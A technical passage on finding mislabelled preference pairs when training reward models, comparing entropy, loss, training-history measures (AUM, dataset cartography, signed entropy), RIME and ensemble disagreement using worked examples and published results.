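A developer who has trained one reward model can search for wrong labels without collecting new labels. The model's predictions show how uncertain it is about each pair, how strongly it contradicts each label, and how both changed during training. These signs work well on clear pairs but are much weaker near the decision boundary, where annotators make mistakes most often.

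### Entropy ranks pairs by their predicted margin

For a pair with a predicted margin of m, the slope of the entropy (in natural logarithms) with respect to m is

dH/dm = −m · σ(m) · (1 − σ(m))

The slope is negative when m is positive and positive when m is negative, so entropy falls as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. It is 0.99 bits at a margin of 0.2, 0.84 at a margin of 1 and 0.28 at a margin of 3. Sorting pairs from highest to lowest entropy therefore gives exactly the same order as sorting them from smallest to largest absolute predicted margin. (With three or more classes, entropy also depends on how the probability is divided among the less likely classes, so the two orders can differ.)

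This order is useful if wrong labels cluster near the boundary. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 have a true margin of 0.2, 3,000 a margin of 1 and 6,000 a margin of 3, and logistic noise produced 1,542 wrong labels. If the predicted margins equal the true ones, 45% of the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest entropy are wrong, compared with 15% in the whole dataset. A developer who can pay for 1,000 new annotations would therefore do well to use them on those pairs.

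But entropy ignores the label, so it cannot separate the 450 wrong labels on these pairs from the 550 correct ones.

### Loss works best on clear pairs

Unlike entropy, the cross-entropy loss depends on the label. At a margin of 3, the loss is 0.05 for a correct label and 3.05 for a wrong one, so the wrong label is easy to spot. The difference is much smaller at a margin of 0.2, where the losses are 0.60 and 0.80.

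If the predicted margins were exactly right, every wrong label would have a loss above ln 2 (about 0.69) and every correct label a loss below it, so even this small difference would be enough to tell them apart. But real predictions contain errors, and a small error can reverse the sign of a margin of 0.2. Suppose the errors in the same dataset's predicted margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows which labels a developer would flag with a loss cutoff of 0.69, which flags every label that contradicts the prediction, and with a stricter cutoff of 2.

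| True margin | Wrong labels | Cutoff 0.69: wrong labels flagged | Cutoff 0.69: correct labels flagged | Cutoff 2: wrong labels flagged | Cutoff 2: correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 261 | 231 | 22 | 11 |
| 1 | 807 | 679 | 348 | 158 | 5 |
| 3 | 285 | 285 | 8 | 249 | 0 |

The lower cutoff finds 79% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flags are correct. On the closest pairs, 53% of the labels it flags are wrong, hardly more than the 45% expected from picking labels at random from those pairs. With the stricter cutoff, 96% of the flagged labels are wrong, but it finds only 28% of all wrong labels and 5% of those on the closest pairs. Removing the labels it flags would raise the closest pairs' share of the remaining wrong labels from 29% to 38%.

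### Memorisation removes both signals

These calculations assume that a label has no influence on the prediction used to check it. This assumption fails when the network has memorised its training data. If the network gives every training label a probability of 99%, then every pair has an entropy of 0.08 bits and every label has a loss of 0.01. Entropy then can't be used to tell close pairs from clear ones, or loss to tell wrong labels from correct ones.

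Early stopping avoids this by using the network before it has memorised individual labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs, the network at first gives the better response a probability of 80%, so the loss is 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a wrong one. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) stop at the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal training run. But the right moment may differ between pairs. A network that has learned the common patterns may not yet have learned the rare ones, so correct labels on unusual pairs can also have a high loss.

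Confident learning uses held-out predictions, so a label has no influence on the prediction it is compared with. If training passes over the data only once, the loss on each label just before the network learns from it serves the same purpose without extra computation, although the losses on the first pairs come from a barely trained network.

Neither remedy adds information about close pairs, where a wrong label gives only slightly higher loss than a correct one, even if the network has memorised nothing.

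Held-out predictions can also be overconfident. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) examined models trained only on clear preferences between Chinese-to-English translations. On held-out pairs of equally good translations, the models mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1. These pairs would have almost no entropy, so a search for uncertain predictions would miss them. If an annotator had to choose a winner for each pair, about half of the choices would contradict the models' predictions and have a very high loss, although neither translation is better. Temperature scaling would reduce these losses but leave the pairs in the same order.

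### Following a label through training

A network usually predicts the opposite of a wrong label on a clear pair before it memorises the label, so its earlier predictions can contain evidence of the error that is missing from its final ones. The four invented pairs in the table all have a margin of 3 in favour of the label after the fifth pass over the data, so their final loss and entropy are identical.

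| Pair and label | Predicted margin in favour of the label, passes 1 to 5 | Mean probability of the label | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, correct label | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.89 | 2.40 |
| Clear pair, wrong label | −1.5, −2, −1, 1, 3 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Close pair, correct label | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 2, 3 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Close pair, wrong label | −0.2, −0.2, 0.3, 1.5, 3 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Both averages separate the wrong label on the clear pair from the other three labels. The averages for the two close pairs differ much less, because the network never gave the wrong label a very low probability.

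*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz et al., 2020) plots every example by its confidence, the mean probability the network gives the assigned label across training passes, and its variability, the standard deviation of that probability. Examples with low confidence and low variability are called "hard to learn" because the network seldom predicts their labels at any stage. Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many of these labels were wrong.

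They tested this on WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a gap and two possible words to fill it. They reversed 1% of the labels, retrained a language model and tried to identify the reversed labels. A simple classifier that used only confidence made no mistakes on a test set with equal numbers of reversed and original labels. One that used only variability had an F1 score of 70%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong labels that the method flags.) But they reversed labels only among the examples that were easiest to learn. In preference data, this would be like reversing labels only on pairs with large margins, where loss already detects wrong labels well.

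Their check on the original labels is more informative. The classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the shares were 76% and 4%. (They describe drawing 50 flagged examples from each dataset, which does not fit the count of 31 for WinoGrande.)

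The reported figures do not separate mislabelled examples from ambiguous ones, and confidence may not either. In the part of SNLI with five votes per example, annotators often disagreed on low-confidence examples, and variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence gave. A preference pair that splits careful annotators could therefore have the same training history as a mislabelled pair.

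Pleiss and colleagues average the margin instead of the probability:

AUM = (1/T) · Σ_t m_t

Here AUM stands for area under the margin, T is the number of training passes and m_t is the margin in favour of the assigned label after pass t. When images are sorted into many classes, m_t is the score of the assigned class minus the highest score of any other class. For a preference pair, AUM is the average predicted margin in favour of the recorded winner. This average is steadier than the margin after any one pass. In Pleiss and colleagues' plots, the margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled image crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few passes.

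Pleiss and colleagues set the AUM threshold for suspicion by adding an invented class and assigning a random sample of training images to it. The network can only learn these labels by memorising them, as it does with wrong labels. They then treat any other image as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of this sample. Precision and recall were consistently at least 90% at high rates of uniform noise.

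The method did worse when people could mistake each class for only one other class. At noise rates of 30% and 40%, it missed many of the wrong labels. Suppose 40% of bird images have the label "dog". The network learns to give "bird" a probability of about 60% and "dog" about 40%, so the margin of a wrong label is only −0.41. Images in the invented class have far lower margins because that class is much harder to predict, which makes the cutoff too low to catch the mislabelled birds. With 40% of this noise in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, removing the flagged images reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. At 20% noise, the error fell from 23.7% to 10.3%.

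Pleiss and colleagues expect such systematic noise to be uncommon. But in a two-way comparison, a wrong label can only be the other label, and flip probabilities of 30% to 40% are plausible on close pairs.

### The signed entropy integral

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, add the missing label to entropy by giving it a sign. Signed entropy is +H(p) if the network's most likely class matches the assigned label and −H(p) if it does not. The signed entropy integral (SEI) is the sum over all T passes:

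SEI = Σ_t s_t · H(p_t)

where s_t is +1 when the prediction and the label agree after pass t and −1 when they disagree. A network that contradicts a label for most of its training gives it a negative total. A difficult but correct label may begin with negative terms, but positive ones follow once the network has learned it.

The threshold again comes from deliberately mislabelled examples. With N examples in K classes, Li, Zheng and colleagues assign N/(K + 1) of them to an invented class and use the average SEI of this group as the threshold. They flag any remaining example whose SEI falls below it.

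Tests of the method used images of skin lesions, retinas and prostate tissue with two kinds of added label noise. Symmetric noise replaces a label with any other class at random. Confusion-based noise favours the classes that a reference network tends to confuse. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Images and noise | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, symmetric | 50.4 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
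| Skin, confusion-based | 47.8 | 67.3 | 79.9 |
| Retina, symmetric | 45.2 | 63.4 | 78.2 |
| Retina, confusion-based | 46.6 | 62.8 | 73.0 |
| Prostate, symmetric | 72.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Prostate, confusion-based | 73.2 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Flagging every label (calculated) | 18.2 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

SEI beat all ten competing methods in every one of these tests. As the last row shows, F1 rises with the noise rate even for a method that flags everything, so the scores at 50% noise are less impressive than they first appear. Confusion-based noise, which is closer to margin-dependent noise, usually lowered the scores on the skin and retina images but made little difference on the prostate images.

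Two further tests used natural label errors. On chest X-rays, SEI had an F1 score of 83.6% and AUM had 80.3%. The noisy labels came from medical reports and the reference labels from a majority of five radiologists. On CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs labelled by human annotators, SEI scored 81.4%. The next best method, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours, scored 79.2%, and AUM scored 74.5%. Two methods based on cross-validation, a form of held-out prediction, scored 65.2% and 74.7% on the X-rays and 59.8% and 67.6% on the photographs. So held-out prediction is not always better than a training history, though these methods also differ from SEI in other ways.

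Without the sign, the integral detected wrong labels poorly. At 50% confusion-based noise, it scored between 61% and 66% on the three medical datasets, below the 66.7% that flagging every label would score. Signed entropy from the last pass alone did no better, scoring 57% to 63%.

Restricting the sum to the first half of training also lowered the scores, which seems to conflict with Pleiss and colleagues' advice to stop early. However, the two formulas treat memorised labels differently. Suppose the clear pair with the wrong label in the earlier table goes through five more training passes, each with a margin of 5. Its AUM rises from −0.10 to 2.45, but its SEI only from −0.94 to −0.65 bits, because confident predictions have almost no entropy. With SEI, later passes can therefore add information about difficult correct labels without cancelling the early evidence against wrong ones.

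The same property is a problem in a two-way comparison. A prediction that contradicts the label by a margin of 5 contributes −0.06 bits, while one that contradicts it by 0.2 contributes −0.99 bits. The less confident prediction therefore counts about 17 times as much, although the confident one is much better evidence of a wrong label. This matters less for image classification with many classes if mislabelled examples keep a high entropy throughout training, as Li, Zheng and colleagues observed. On preference pairs, a low SEI could mean little more than that the pair is close and the network slightly favours the other response.

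The threshold would also need to change. With two classes, the invented class used to set it would take a third of the data, and a reward model's single score cannot represent a third class. A developer could instead reverse a random sample of preference labels, but some reversals would correct existing errors. The sample would also contain many clear pairs, whose wrong labels are easier to detect than those of pairs near the boundary.

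Li, Zheng and colleagues tested SEI only on images. They also assume that each example has a single correct label and exclude disagreement between annotators from the method's scope, so we can't tell from its scores how it would treat ambiguous preference pairs.

### RIME, a loss-based detector for robot control

Researchers in robot control have tested the detection of wrong labels on preference comparisons. A simulated robot produces short clips of movement, a teacher says which of two clips is better, and a reward model learns from the answers while the robot learns from the reward model. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks the labels during this process by measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that names one winner, this equals the cross-entropy loss.

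RIME keeps a label if its loss is below

−ln L + α·L + β·s

Here L is the largest loss among the labels the method treated as correct in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, α is 0.5, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. The first two terms approximate the lowest loss a wrong label can have if no correct label has a loss above L. They give 3.02 at L = 0.05 and 0.81 at L = 0.60, close to the losses of wrong labels at margins of 3 and 0.2 in the earlier example.

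The last term allows for correct labels on unfamiliar movements, but it also lets wrong labels through. With L = 0.60, β = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 1.31, and a label's loss exceeds it only if the model predicts a margin of at least 1.0 against that label. RIME would therefore keep a wrong label on a pair with a predicted margin of 0.2. It reverses a label only if the loss is above 6.9, which means the model gives the label a probability below 0.1%. It leaves labels whose loss is between the two thresholds out of the update.

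RIME worked well against uniform noise. With 30% of the labels reversed, a simulated walking robot trained with RIME achieved an average return (total reward) of 741, compared with 431 with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. When Cheng, Xiong and colleagues removed only the lower threshold, the return fell to 492, so filtering accounted for much of the gain.

In another RIME experiment, five students with no knowledge of robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot that was learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. With only 100 labels, the robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The students' errors were probably not uniform, but the experiment covered only one task with very few labels and did not measure how many of the errors RIME found.

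### Noise near the predicted boundary

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME against input-dependent noise. A scripted teacher chose the clip with the higher true return, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of its labels, either at random (uniform noise) or in one of the following ways:

- Similarity noise is more likely to reverse labels on similar clips. One version compares the recorded movements directly, and another compares summaries of them from a neural network.
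- Magnitude noise depends on differences in a chosen feature, such as the force at the robot's joints.
- Margin-dependent noise reverses the labels with the smallest absolute predicted margin.
- Hybrid noise combines a small predicted margin with similarity or magnitude.
- Adversarial noise reverses the labels whose wrong versions would have the lowest loss, so that RIME is least likely to notice.

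The margin-dependent version is the threshold noise model described earlier, but with the predicted margin in place of the true one, so the pairs it affects change as the reward model learns. Early in training, the model may predict a small margin for two clips of very different quality, and the noise can then reverse their label. RIME cannot detect such errors from the loss, because the loss is about 0.69 for either label when the predicted margin is close to zero.

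The main experiments used three simulated robots and five runs with different random seeds for each condition. The table shows RIME's average final return, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Task and noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform | 848 ± 99 | 633 ± 153 | 363 ± 177 | 120 ± 104 |
| Walker, margin-dependent | 918 ± 65 | 674 ± 214 | 498 ± 130 | 113 ± 125 |
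| HalfCheetah, uniform | 652 ± 84 | 555 ± 79 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 |
| HalfCheetah, margin-dependent | 550 ± 222 | 455 ± 136 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 |
| Quadruped, uniform | 575 ± 270 | 328 ± 168 | 313 ± 194 | 102 ± 25 |
| Quadruped, margin-dependent | 460 ± 240 | 340 ± 181 | 195 ± 118 | 120 ± 93 |

On HalfCheetah, margin-dependent noise lowered the return far more at the two highest noise rates, where the differences are about five and seven times their standard errors. The other ten differences in the table are all less than twice their standard errors, including the one on Walker at 30%, where the return was higher under margin-dependent noise. With only five runs and such a large spread, those ten comparisons cannot show which noise is worse.

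Results were more consistent on three tasks with a simulated robot arm, where margin-dependent noise gave a lower average return than uniform noise in all 12 combinations of task and noise rate. Seven of the differences were more than twice their standard error. When the arm had to press a button, for example, the return at 30% noise was 2,782 with uniform noise and 865 with margin-dependent noise.

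Li, Kethireddy and Das interpret a lower return as a sign that the errors were harder for RIME to detect. But they do not report precision or recall, and a low return could also mean that the undetected errors were more harmful. PEBBLE has no detector, so its results help to separate these explanations. On HalfCheetah at 30% noise, PEBBLE's return fell from 466 under uniform noise to 322 under margin-dependent noise, while RIME's fell from 473 to 182. Margin-dependent errors seem to be more harmful in themselves on this task, and RIME's filtering seems to increase the harm.

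Two other methods without a detector, RUNE and SURF, also beat RIME under margin-dependent noise on HalfCheetah. At 30% noise, RUNE scored 413 and SURF 213. At 40%, where RIME learned almost nothing, PEBBLE scored 188, RUNE 211 and SURF 171. One possible reason is that when a reward model is trained on wrong labels, its predictions start to contradict correct labels, which RIME then discards or reverses.

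RIME did well on some tasks, however. Li, Kethireddy and Das report that it was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Their tables of final returns show another method ahead in fewer cases: 26, 16 and 9 out of 32, respectively. If all four methods were equally good, another method would be ahead of RIME in about 24 of 32 cases. By that standard, RIME did well on Walker and Quadruped and about as well as chance on HalfCheetah.

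The adversarial noise also had mixed effects. On Walker, RIME's average return was higher under adversarial noise than under uniform noise at all four noise rates, although the researchers had designed the adversarial errors to escape RIME's detector. On HalfCheetah at a 40% noise rate, RIME's average return was 26 under adversarial noise, compared with 309 under uniform noise.

Li, Kethireddy and Das then replaced the scripted teacher with vision-language models, which compared images of the robot's progress. They used Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and compared each model's labels with uniform noise at the same error rate. In CartPole, the task is to balance a pole on a cart, and returns closer to zero are better. In Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal.

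| Task and teacher | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabelled almost half of the CartPole comparisons, yet the policy trained on its labels did far better than one trained with the same amount of uniform noise. Most of the mistakes were on similar images, such as poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions, so the reward model could still learn the goal from the labels on clearly different images. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which errors on close pairs left the rewards for clear pairs mostly intact.

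Some mistakes in Soccer had a different cause. One model missed a ball that was already in the goal, and its output described the ball as out of view, even though the pair had a clear difference. No teacher produced a policy that solved this task. The larger models had only one run each, and the order of the results changes from row to row, so the table is not enough to establish whether a vision-language model's errors are generally easier or harder to learn from than uniform ones.

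## Ensemble disagreement and the separation of ambiguity from ignorance

A reward model's prediction can have high entropy either because two responses are about equally good or because the model has seen too few similar pairs. Training an ensemble, a set of several models called its members, can help distinguish these cases. If all the members predict a probability of one half, more data of the same kind probably won't change their predictions. If half of them strongly favour one response and half the other, it probably will.

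### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

Let p_m be the probability that member m gives to the first response being better, and let p̄ be the average over all M members. Now pick a member at random and draw a label with that member's probability. To someone who doesn't know which member it was, the label has an entropy of H(p̄). To someone who does know, it has an entropy of H(p_m). The average difference between the two is the mutual information I between the label and the choice of member, so

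H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The average member entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when we know which member to believe. Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, and equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average member entropy. It can't be negative, because entropy is concave, and it is zero only when all members give the same probability.

Suppose four ensemble members all predict 0.5 for one pair. The total entropy is 1 bit, the average member entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. For another pair, two members predict 0.95 and two predict 0.05. The mean is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of mutual information. A search for pairs with high total entropy would not distinguish between the two.

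*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives an extreme example of uncertainty without disagreement. If the two responses in a pair are identical, every ensemble member gives a probability of one half. Total entropy is at its maximum, but mutual information is zero because there is nothing to learn.

The variance of the label splits in the same way, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, explains:

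p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) · Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + Var(p_m)

For the four members at 0.5, this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the divided ensemble, it is 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025.

Label noise near the decision boundary mainly raises the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. If annotators mistakenly reverse 40% of their choices on a large group of similar pairs, members with enough data all learn the same probability, closer to one half, and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, falls towards zero. The labels can therefore be noisy even when the members agree. High average entropy doesn't identify the cause, because careless annotators, near-ties and differences in taste all push the learned probability towards one half.

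### Disagreement also depends on the predicted margin

The variance of the members' probabilities partly measures how close a pair is to the predicted boundary. A small change in the predicted margin changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so

Var(probability) ≈ (p(1 − p))² · Var(predicted margin)

Mutual information depends less strongly on the margin. In natural logarithms, it is approximately ½ · p(1 − p) · Var(predicted margin). The table shows both measures for an ensemble whose predicted margins always have a standard deviation of 0.5.

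| Mean predicted margin | Variance of the probability | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0156 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |

The spread of the members' margins is the same in all three rows, but the variance of the probability is about 31 times as large at a mean margin of 0 as at a mean margin of 3, and the mutual information is about 5.5 times as large. Sorting pairs by either measure is therefore partly the same as sorting them by entropy. To find out whether disagreement adds information, a developer would have to compare pairs with similar mean margins.

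### Ten reward models trained on the same comparisons

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used an ensemble to look for wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same comparisons, shuffling the order each time. For each pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten predicted margins in favour of the labelled winner, and called the mean the pair's preference strength. The table shows three of their examples and adds the probability of the label at the mean margin and the approximate spread of the ten probabilities.

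| Request in the prompt | Mean predicted margin | Standard deviation | Probability of the label | Spread of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| Help with a running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 50% | 5.5 points |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% | 0.01 points |

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean, so on average the models scored the response that the annotator had rejected higher. When Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean into 20 groups, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle groups and rose towards both ends. They suggest that models agree less on serious errors and very strong preferences.

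Differences in reward scale could also explain this pattern. If one member's rewards are all 10% larger than another's, the two members rank every pair identically, but their margins differ by about 0.9 on the address pair and by almost nothing on the running pair. When the margins are converted to probabilities, the spread is largest for the running pair, where the margin is near zero. The models also agreed about the study question, since the mean of −5.86 is almost eight standard deviations below zero. That agreement is the evidence against the label, so Wang and colleagues used the mean, not the standard deviation, to select suspect labels.

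Wang and colleagues calculated these scores on the same pairs that the models had trained on, so training had already shifted all ten margins towards each wrong label. This matters most for close pairs, where a small shift can turn a negative mean margin positive, so the method may miss many wrong labels on these pairs. They report training their reward models for a single pass over the data, which limits the problem. In their training curves, accuracy on training and validation pairs rose together during the first pass, and only training accuracy kept improving afterwards. By about 10,000 steps, or roughly two passes, most of a standard model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

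Wang and colleagues ran a separate check on the validation set of about 17,000 pairs, whose labels the models had not seen. They sorted the pairs by preference strength, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group with strength near zero and 95.6% in the highest group. Memorisation can't explain these results, though GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, such as a bias towards longer answers.

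The lowest group contains only about 3% of the validation pairs, while a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean. Many of those means are close to zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the original label about half the time. A negative mean alone is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than a mean of −5.86.

### Training on the weakest and strongest preferences

Wang and colleagues then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining six did much better, although the highest group did not produce the best model.

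The researchers conclude that the lowest groups contain incorrect labels, but their grouping method would produce much the same result even if every label were correct. Suppose the ensemble has learned that long answers are usually better. The lowest groups will then contain many pairs in which the annotator chose the short answer, including pairs where the short answer was better. A model trained only on these pairs will learn to prefer short answers and do badly on ordinary pairs. Its low accuracy shows that the group's labels contradict the ensemble's general pattern, which correct labels can also do.

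When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the two lowest groups, models trained on these groups became much more accurate on the validation set. This improvement doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong, because reversing correct but unusual labels would also make the groups agree with the general pattern. The GPT-4 check is better evidence that many labels at the low end are wrong.

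Label smoothing is a milder change. It replaces the label 1 with 1 − α and the label 0 with α, which gives the loss

loss = −(1 − α)·log σ(r_w − r_l) − α·log(1 − σ(r_w − r_l))

With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a predicted margin of 2.2, so a larger margin brings no benefit. Smoothing reduced the harm from the lowest tenth of the data and helped considerably on the highest tenth, but it made almost no difference on the pairs ranked between 30% and 40%, where the two responses were nearly equal. On the highest tenth, ordinary training quickly reduced the training loss to almost zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model had learned superficial patterns.

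Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive margin, which requires a larger difference in reward when the ensemble's preference is stronger:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − μ)

Here μ is the ensemble's mean margin for the pair. (The paper prints μ outside σ, where it would be a constant with no effect on training.) If μ is 3, the new model must predict a margin of 3 to reach a loss of 0.69, which it would reach at a margin of zero without μ. If μ is −5.86, the gradient at a predicted margin of zero has a magnitude of only 0.003 instead of 0.5, so the adaptive margin also reduces the influence of suspect labels. On its own, the adaptive margin gave a slight improvement on nearly equal pairs and on the strongest preferences. Combining it with smoothing worked particularly well on the strongest preferences.

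In the full training runs, Wang and colleagues compared a standard model with four alternatives: flipping suspect labels, adding the adaptive margin, doing both, and combining the adaptive margin with smoothing for pairs with a negative mean. The results depended on the validation labels. Against the original labels, the standard model and the margin-only model were the most accurate, but their accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. Against GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed, the accuracy of these two models fluctuated, while the three methods that corrected or smoothed labels were stable.

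Most of the differences between methods came from validation pairs with weak or negative preference strength. The original labels are least reliable on these pairs, so the uncorrected models may have had higher accuracy only because they learned the annotators' mistakes. The corrected models score better against GPT-4's labels, but those are not an independent ground truth either.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the standard and adaptive-margin reward models, the drift increased rapidly and erratically late in training, whereas with the other three it grew steadily. GPT-4 then compared the language models' answers to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. All four alternatives improved clearly on the standard method for harmful prompts, but less so for ordinary ones. Since the adaptive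 margin alone also improved the answers, correcting labels can't account for the whole gain.

### High disagreement predicts model errors

Formenti and colleagues tested whether disagreement among five preference models predicts the ensemble's mistakes. They had one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label the better response in each pair of UltraFeedback responses. The preference models all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and each trained on about 10,000 pairs, with no prompts shared between training sets. On 37,614 new pairs, the individual models agreed with DeepSeek's labels 74.1% to 75.2% of the time, and their average prediction agreed 75.7% of the time.

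The researchers then sorted the new pairs by the variance of the five probabilities. The ensemble was 92.0% accurate in the tenth with the lowest variance, and its accuracy fell with each successive tenth, to 59.4% in the one with the highest variance. But that last tenth contained only about 17% of the ensemble's errors, so a search limited to it would miss most of them.

The link between variance and the margin probably explains part of this pattern. Formenti and colleagues compared variance with mutual information and with the distance of the mean probability from one half, which ranks pairs in the same order as total entropy. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct prediction, so guessing gives 0.5.

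| Measure | AUROC | Error rate in the most uncertain tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability close to one half | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Mutual information | 0.654 | 39.7% |

Measures more closely tied to the predicted margin detected errors better. Disagreement did worse on this test than the mean alone, though it may help when combined with the mean.

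DeepSeek may also label pairs near the boundary inconsistently. The researchers used one label for each of these pairs, so if DeepSeek would choose differently when asked again about a near-tie, some of the ensemble's apparent errors come from that inconsistency.

Variance that identifies model errors doesn't necessarily identify label errors, because it doesn't depend on the recorded label. Where the ensemble is often wrong, its contradiction of a label is also weak evidence that the label is wrong. If 10% of the training labels were wrong at every level of variance, we could apply Bayes' rule with the accuracies that Formenti and colleagues measured. A label that contradicts the ensemble would then have a 56% chance of being wrong in the tenth with the lowest variance, but only a 14% chance in the tenth with the highest. In that case, high disagreement within the ensemble is a reason to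 distrust its correction rather than the label.

With margin-dependent noise, this difference can disappear. If the flip probability is 5% where variance is lowest and 30% where it is highest, a contradicted label has about a 38% chance of being wrong in both cases.

In another experiment, Formenti and colleagues trained two language models to search for disagreement, one by writing responses that kept the variance low and the other by writing alternatives that raised it. Training increased the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139. But the share of all pairs on which the ensemble reversed DeepSeek's preference fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, while the share with both high variance and a reversed preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. More disagreement therefore didn't mean more errors overall, although a developer who could check only high-variance pairs would have found more errors after training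 than before.

### No uncertainty method wins everywhere

Training five or ten complete reward models is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to get several predictions. *RewardUQ* compares four methods:

- An ensemble of small networks that all use the same language model's internal representation of a response.
- An ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of the language model.
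- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly disables a random part of one model's internal representation and records how much the reward changes.
- A Bayesian linear model, which calculates the uncertainty of the final layer's weights from the training data.

Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The study counts a comparison as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. It then ranks the methods with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. If A is the overall accuracy, C the share of pairs with confident correct predictions and W the share with confident wrong predictions, the score is

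C / (A + 0.2·(1 − A)) − W / ((1 − A) + 0.2·A)

For example, a model that is 75% accurate, with 60% of pairs confidently right and 5% confidently wrong, scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625.

The comparison used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three training datasets and RewardBench as the test. The Bayesian linear model scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better after training on UltraFeedback. The size and previous training of the starting language model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave this model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the study attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

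The intervals for two responses can overlap even when the ensemble members agree on the margin between them. Suppose one member scores the responses 1.2 and 0.4, and another scores them 2.2 and 1.4. Both predict a margin of 0.8, but each response's reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, so with β = 1 the intervals overlap. The study reduces this problem for its ensembles with a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. Measuring the spread of the margins instead would remove it.

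The RewardBench test also measures model errors, not wrong training labels. It can show whether a method's confident predictions are reliable, which is useful for checking labels, but it can't show how many wrong labels the method would find.

### When all members memorise the same label

Ensembles can agree on a wrong answer. Formenti and colleagues mention this limitation of their disagreement measure. It is particularly likely when all members train on the same labels. Shuffling the data, as Wang and colleagues did, changes when a member trains on a wrong label but not whether it does. After enough passes through the data, every member may have memorised the label.

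The table shows four invented ensembles on a clear pair. Each member gives the recorded label a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05.

| Label and training | Members' probabilities for the label | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
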